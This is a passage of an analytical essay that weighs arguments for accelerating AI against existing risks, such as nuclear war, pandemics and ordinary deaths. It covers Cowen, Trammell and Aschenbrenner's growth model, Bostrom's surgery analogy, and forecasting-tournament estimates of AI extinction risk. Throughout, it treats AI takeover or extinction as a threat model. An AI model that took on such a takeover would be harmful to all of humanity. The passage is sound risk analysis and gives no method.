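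A bad enough record of failed predictions can make an alarm almost worthless as evidence, but it can't make the alarm a sign of safety unless people are somehow more likely to raise one when there is no danger. The record also reduces only the weight of the alarm itself. METR's account of what hundreds of agents did in July is a different kind of evidence, and people have to judge it separately. Landau-Taylor, who wrote in April, agrees that people should examine each prediction on its technical merits, and he asks for a complete argument that justifies every critical step.

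Hubinger and Christiano didn't forecast famines for the 1970s, so Ehrlich's mistakes aren't evidence about their judgment. But they might share his method. Ehrlich and the British Air Staff both extrapolated from a few bad cases and gave too little weight to how people would respond, such as by leaving crowded districts or having fewer children. Amodei's forecast for the internet is open to the same criticism.

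Reassuring forecasts have also failed. General Groves overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, and the designers of Castle Bravo underestimated its power. Anyone who trusts alarmists less because of their past mistakes should be just as wary of the people who said there was nothing to worry about.

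## The argument that the risk was already high

A person can take nuclear war and pandemics seriously and still be calm about AI, or even want it sooner. The baseline argument, that the world was already dangerous without AI, supports this attitude. Unlike the track-record argument, it doesn't require earlier warnings to have been wrong. Its supporters use different baselines. Some count any disaster that could ruin civilization, others count only existential catastrophes, and supporters of one prominent version count ordinary deaths from disease and old age.

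### No safe path to stay on

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nearly all living Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history." Their country dominated much of the world, and they had seen no truly radical change in technology. He thought this calm would end whatever anyone decided about AI, so "ongoing stasis" was not an option. With AI, people would at least get something in return for the upheaval. He added that AI could help with other existential risks, and that a pause might let China take the lead.

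In a Bloomberg column that November, which Advisor Perspectives republished, Cowen applied the argument directly to risk. "Our default path, without AI, is hardly comforting," he wrote, naming supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear war. He said that people need better science to limit such dangers, and judged that AI was more likely to lower the total risk than to raise it.

Cowen's essay also recommended "radical agnosticism." Nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, he argued, so nobody can foresee what AI will do, and extinction is only one of many distant possibilities. Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander argued that people would not relax if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching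 the Earth, even though they would be very uncertain about it.

Alexander argued that a base rate doesn't settle the matter either. By his reasoning, the risk is near zero if the base rate comes from a hundred major inventions that didn't cause extinction, but near 100% if it comes from the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor. His own estimate was 33%.

He is right that uncertainty is no reason for calm. Uncertainty is also a problem for Cowen's optimism, because if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, Cowen can't know that it will reduce other risks. He came close to conceding this in his column, where he wrote that there is no scientific way to measure whether AI raises or lowers the total risk, but that he would choose a world with more intelligence.

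However, Alexander's reply doesn't address the claim that there is no safe alternative. Cowen imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane that might not be able to land, and answered, in effect, that the airport isn't safe either. That could justify boarding, but only if the airport is dangerous enough compared with the plane, and Cowen gave no figure for either risk.

He did offer some indirect evidence about the plane. If investors expected AI to end the world, he argued, they would bet on falling prices, and hardly any do. This is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody could collect on such a bet afterward, and a sudden takeover would leave no time to collect beforehand.

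### Leaving a dangerous period faster

Carl Sagan and Derek Parfit both thought humanity might be passing through a "time of perils," when it can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner turned this idea into an economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Trammell is an economist at Oxford, and Aschenbrenner is an investor who used to work at OpenAI.

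In the simplest version, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is then a sum over all the levels of technology that humanity passes through:

total risk = sum of (hazard rate at each level × years spent at that level)

Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology without changing the yearly risk of catastrophe at that level. Suppose humanity needs a hundred years to get through the dangerous levels at its present pace, with a 0.1% risk each year. The total risk is about 9.5%. At twice the pace, getting through them takes fifty years, and the total risk falls to 4.9%. If progress stopped, humanity would stay at a dangerous level until a catastrophe came. Even going back to 1924 would not help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

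This reasoning assumes that advanced technology is eventually safe. In 2022 the philosopher David Thorstad objected that people mostly assert this without a strong defense. Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that safety is a luxury. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies because it badly needs the extra income. A rich society has more to lose and gains less from becoming richer still, so it will pay more to reduce the danger. Risk can therefore rise and then fall as a society develops, much as air pollution has in many countries.

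Thorstad had criticized an earlier version of the model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the new one withstands his criticism. Unlike earlier writers, they have shown that risk could fall for ordinary economic reasons. But their result depends on governments choosing a sensible level of safety, so it doesn't show that risk will fall. They acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse the result, and cite researchers who argue that current policy is far from sensible.

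The model is also hard to apply to AI. It supports speeding up all technology at the same rate, so that vaccines arrive sooner along with dangerous pathogens, but that support does not extend to speeding up AI alone. The simple version covers only the danger of living with an existing technology, such as nuclear arsenals. The fear of an AI takeover is mostly about the danger at the moment a new technology is created, which economists call transition risk.

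For transition risk, the effect of speed is ambiguous. Suppose the yearly risk from developing a technology rises with the speed of development raised to some power *z*. The number of years it takes falls in proportion to the speed, so

total risk ∝ speed<sup>*z*</sup> ÷ speed = speed<sup>*z* − 1</sup>

If *z* is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. In Russian roulette, similarly, pulling the trigger faster doesn't change the risk of each pull, and the only way to be safer is to stop playing. If *z* is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. When Amodei said in September 2026 that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, he implied that *z* is well above 1 for AI. A society that responds well to the danger can tolerate a higher *z*, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies.

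### Surgery for a fatal condition

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made him one of the best-known writers on the danger of AI, so his recent case for building superintelligence fairly soon surprised many readers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will soon die anyway. His baseline is the 170,000 deaths that occur every day, mostly from disease and old age.

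His simplest calculation compares life expectancies. The average person has about 40 years left. If a superintelligence cured aging, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that building it kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

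which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit drops to 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. When waiting is possible, Bostrom often recommends it. If the risk starts at 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, his basic model favors a delay of about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the model favors a delay of about nine years. He suggests that developers move quickly until they have a very capable system, then pause briefly to study it before deploying it widely.

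Bostrom's baseline has almost nothing to do with the survival of civilization, because he counts about 62 million deaths a year, which births more than replace. Without nuclear weapons or any possibility of an asteroid impact, his limit would still be close to 97%. His argument would also apply if humanity were otherwise certain to last a billion years. In his calculation, everyone dying at once is worse than everyone dying separately over the coming decades only because people lose an average of 40 years of life. Parfit would have said that this calculation leaves out nearly everything that makes extinction bad.

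Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. This choice most troubles Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written on AI risk for years. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that Bostrom did much to persuade people to care about the far future. He also objects that Bostrom measures years of good life instead of asking what people want. He suspects most people would find it crazy to accept even a 1% risk that AI kills everyone in return for living to 1,000.

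Häggström's strongest objection is about consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, while a company that builds a superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of eight billion people. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom answered similar criticism in the comments on a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted online. He said he would not endorse this way of looking at the question as the correct one overall, but that it could be part of a more complex view. He also said that working out the consequences of a choice can help whoever has the right to make it. Häggström had expected the first answer. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, since policymakers may take the calculation literally.

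Another critic in the comments objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on any faint hope of immortality, since they were all going to die too. That is a good reason not to rely on the calculation alone. But if a superintelligence could prevent 62 million deaths a year, a long delay would still mean losing those lives, and people who want one should explain why it is worth that loss.

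### Adding one risk to another

The other versions of the argument concern risks to civilization, and a high existing risk does not cancel the risk that AI adds. Suppose the risk without AI is 10% over some period, and AI brings an independent risk of 10%. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. If the risk without AI were 50%, the same AI risk would raise the total to 55%. The increase is smaller only because something else is more likely to ruin humanity anyway. In both cases AI reduces the chance of survival by a tenth.

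For AI to lower the total, it has to remove some of the other risks. The most favorable case for the baseline argument is one in which AI carries a single risk at the start and then, if all goes well, eliminates every other danger. If the baseline hazard rate is *h* a year, the total risk over *T* years is the same with and without AI when the one-time risk is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

This is simply the risk that humanity would have faced without AI.

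| Baseline hazard rate per year | Break-even AI risk over a century |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% |

So if the baseline risk is 0.1% a year, an AI that is 5% likely to destroy humanity would still make the century safer, but if the baseline is 0.01%, the same AI would make the century about five times as dangerous.

If AI removed only half of the other risk, the break-even point would fall from 9.5% to about 4.9%. A longer horizon raises it, because the yearly risk keeps accumulating while the risk from AI is taken only once. Over a thousand years, a baseline of 0.1% a year gives a break-even risk of 63%. The longer horizon is the best reply for someone who accepts a small baseline but still wants advanced AI, provided the AI would keep humanity safe for all that time.

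### Which disasters count

The baseline hazard rate therefore matters a great deal, and it depends mostly on what counts as a disaster. If the baseline is Hellman's estimate of the risk of nuclear war, about 1% a year, the break-even AI risk would be 63%. But nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and natural dangers, two of which Cowen listed, hardly raise the figure for extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. Cowen said the dangers on his list might not kill everyone but could deal civilization "a decisive blow."

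The most useful figures for comparing these risks come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters worked in teams, with prizes for good explanations. Rose Hadshar and the institute later wrote up the forecasts on AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The table gives the median forecasts of each by 2100. The expert forecasts on AI come from AI specialists, and those on nuclear weapons come from nuclear specialists.

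| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Adding together their forecasts for nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters gives a chance of about 5.9% for catastrophe and about 0.09% for extinction, compared with 2.13% and 0.38% for AI. By these figures, an AI that eliminated every other danger would make a catastrophe less likely and extinction more likely.

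That calculation is rough. Medians don't add up exactly, and the superforecasters put extinction from all causes at 1%, which leaves about 0.6% for everything except AI. Their AI figures also allow for nobody building very advanced AI this century. In a later survey, those who answered put the chance of extinction at about 1% if AI that can fully replace human labor arrives by 2070, more than four times their ordinary AI figure. This number is more relevant to someone deciding whether to build such AI, and it is higher than even the 0.6%. Nobody asked the same question about catastrophes, where a fourfold increase would eliminate the advantage of having AI.

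The broader baseline can mislead even someone who cares only about people alive today. Suppose the baseline is a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity. Over a century, that is a 9.5% chance of losing 20% of people, or an expected loss of about 1.9%. An AI with a 9.5% chance of killing everyone has an expected death toll five times as high, although the two risks look equal in a table of disaster probabilities. Parfit would consider the gap far larger because he also counted the loss of future generations.

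Ord's 2020 estimates, one in ten for AI and about one in fifteen for everything else, are much higher than the superforecasters' but lead to a similar conclusion. Even an AI that removed all other existential risk would leave humanity slightly worse off over a century.

### Newer forecasts

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. The superforecasters may have given low estimates of extinction risk partly because they expected AI to progress slowly.

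But forecasters who did better on short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction, so short-term accuracy doesn't show which group to believe about 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument didn't change either side's views much.

The most widely noticed figures since then come from people who work on AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% for extinction and Elon Musk's up to 20%. None of the three gave a comparable figure for nuclear war or pandemics. For a 10% risk to break even over a century, the baseline risk of extinction would have to be about 0.1% a year, more than eighty times the rate implied by the dangers the superforecasters named.

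In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction, so this is a reason to worry about AI but is little evidence of whether AI is worse than nuclear war. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Most of them evidently don't accept the argument that the risk was already high enough to justify going faster.

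In a forum post, *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, the writer estimates a 50% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, compared with 0.3% for nuclear war and about 5% for all dangers other than AI combined. The writer calls these numbers poorly thought out and doubts that anyone has produced a reliable combined forecast. Ord, the superforecasters and this writer give estimates for AI that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but they all consider AI a greater existential danger than nuclear war.

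### When AI makes other risks worse

The break-even calculation treats the other risks as fixed until AI removes them. But AI could raise them first, by making missile submarines easier to find or by helping terrorists make engineered pathogens, which account for half of Ord's baseline.

Cowen answered the point about pathogens in his column for Advisor Perspectives by saying that the internet had already made bioweapons a major worry and that AI might help people develop defenses and cures. Both claims are reasonable, but they don't cancel out the danger. An attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people. How long that takes depends on factories and clinical trials as well as intelligence.

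Bostrom concedes more, writing that systems just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make bioweapons, fill the skies with autonomous drones or cause a major war. If death rates change sharply around that time, he expects them to rise. Medical advances would take longer to help, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach people around the world.

Bostrom treats this as a reason to keep any pause short, since people would be waiting in a more dangerous world for a system that could protect them. That may be good advice once such systems exist, but it doesn't strengthen the case for building them, because dangers that AI creates, such as AI-designed pathogens, aren't part of the risk we would face without it.

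The break-even point can fall considerably if AI raises other risks before removing them. Suppose AI triples a baseline risk of 0.1% a year to 0.3% for ten years, and then either destroys humanity or removes all other risk. Over the century, it would break even at a one-time risk of about 6.8%, compared with 9.5% without the temporary increase.

### Now or later

The argument so far compares building advanced AI with never building it, but few people who want a slowdown want to give AI up forever. Bostrom says that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. For people who want to delay AI rather than abandon it, the choice depends on whether the baseline risk is high enough to make waiting more dangerous than going ahead.

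Bostrom cites a model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. Each year of delay exposes humanity to another year of baseline risk but gives researchers time to make AI safer. To have the best chance of survival, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of research raises the chance of a safe outcome by a larger proportion than the baseline hazard rate, and stop waiting when the two are equal.

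The rule shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In one example, AI starts with a 20% risk of killing everyone, and research reduces that risk by a tenth each year.

| What the baseline counts | Hazard rate per year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 8 months |
| Existential catastrophe, high estimate | 0.1% | 29 years |
| Existential catastrophe, low estimate | 0.01% | 51 years |

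The 2.5% figure corresponds to an average of 40 years of life remaining. It is 25 times the higher estimate of existential risk, which is why surgery is so urgent for Bostrom's patient. Someone who uses his surgery analogy to argue that civilization can't wait has switched from the baseline risk of individual death to the baseline existential risk.

Delays of 29 or 51 years shouldn't be taken literally. Research may not go on reducing the risk by a tenth every year, and the calculation ignores everyone who would die in the meantime. It also assumes that a pause would work, and Bostrom lists many ways it might not. Countries might cheat, or work might move into secret military projects. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, which would make later progress sudden and harder to control. These are serious objections to a long pause, but they are mostly about whether governments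 could manage one, and they would be just as serious if the world before AI had been perfectly safe.
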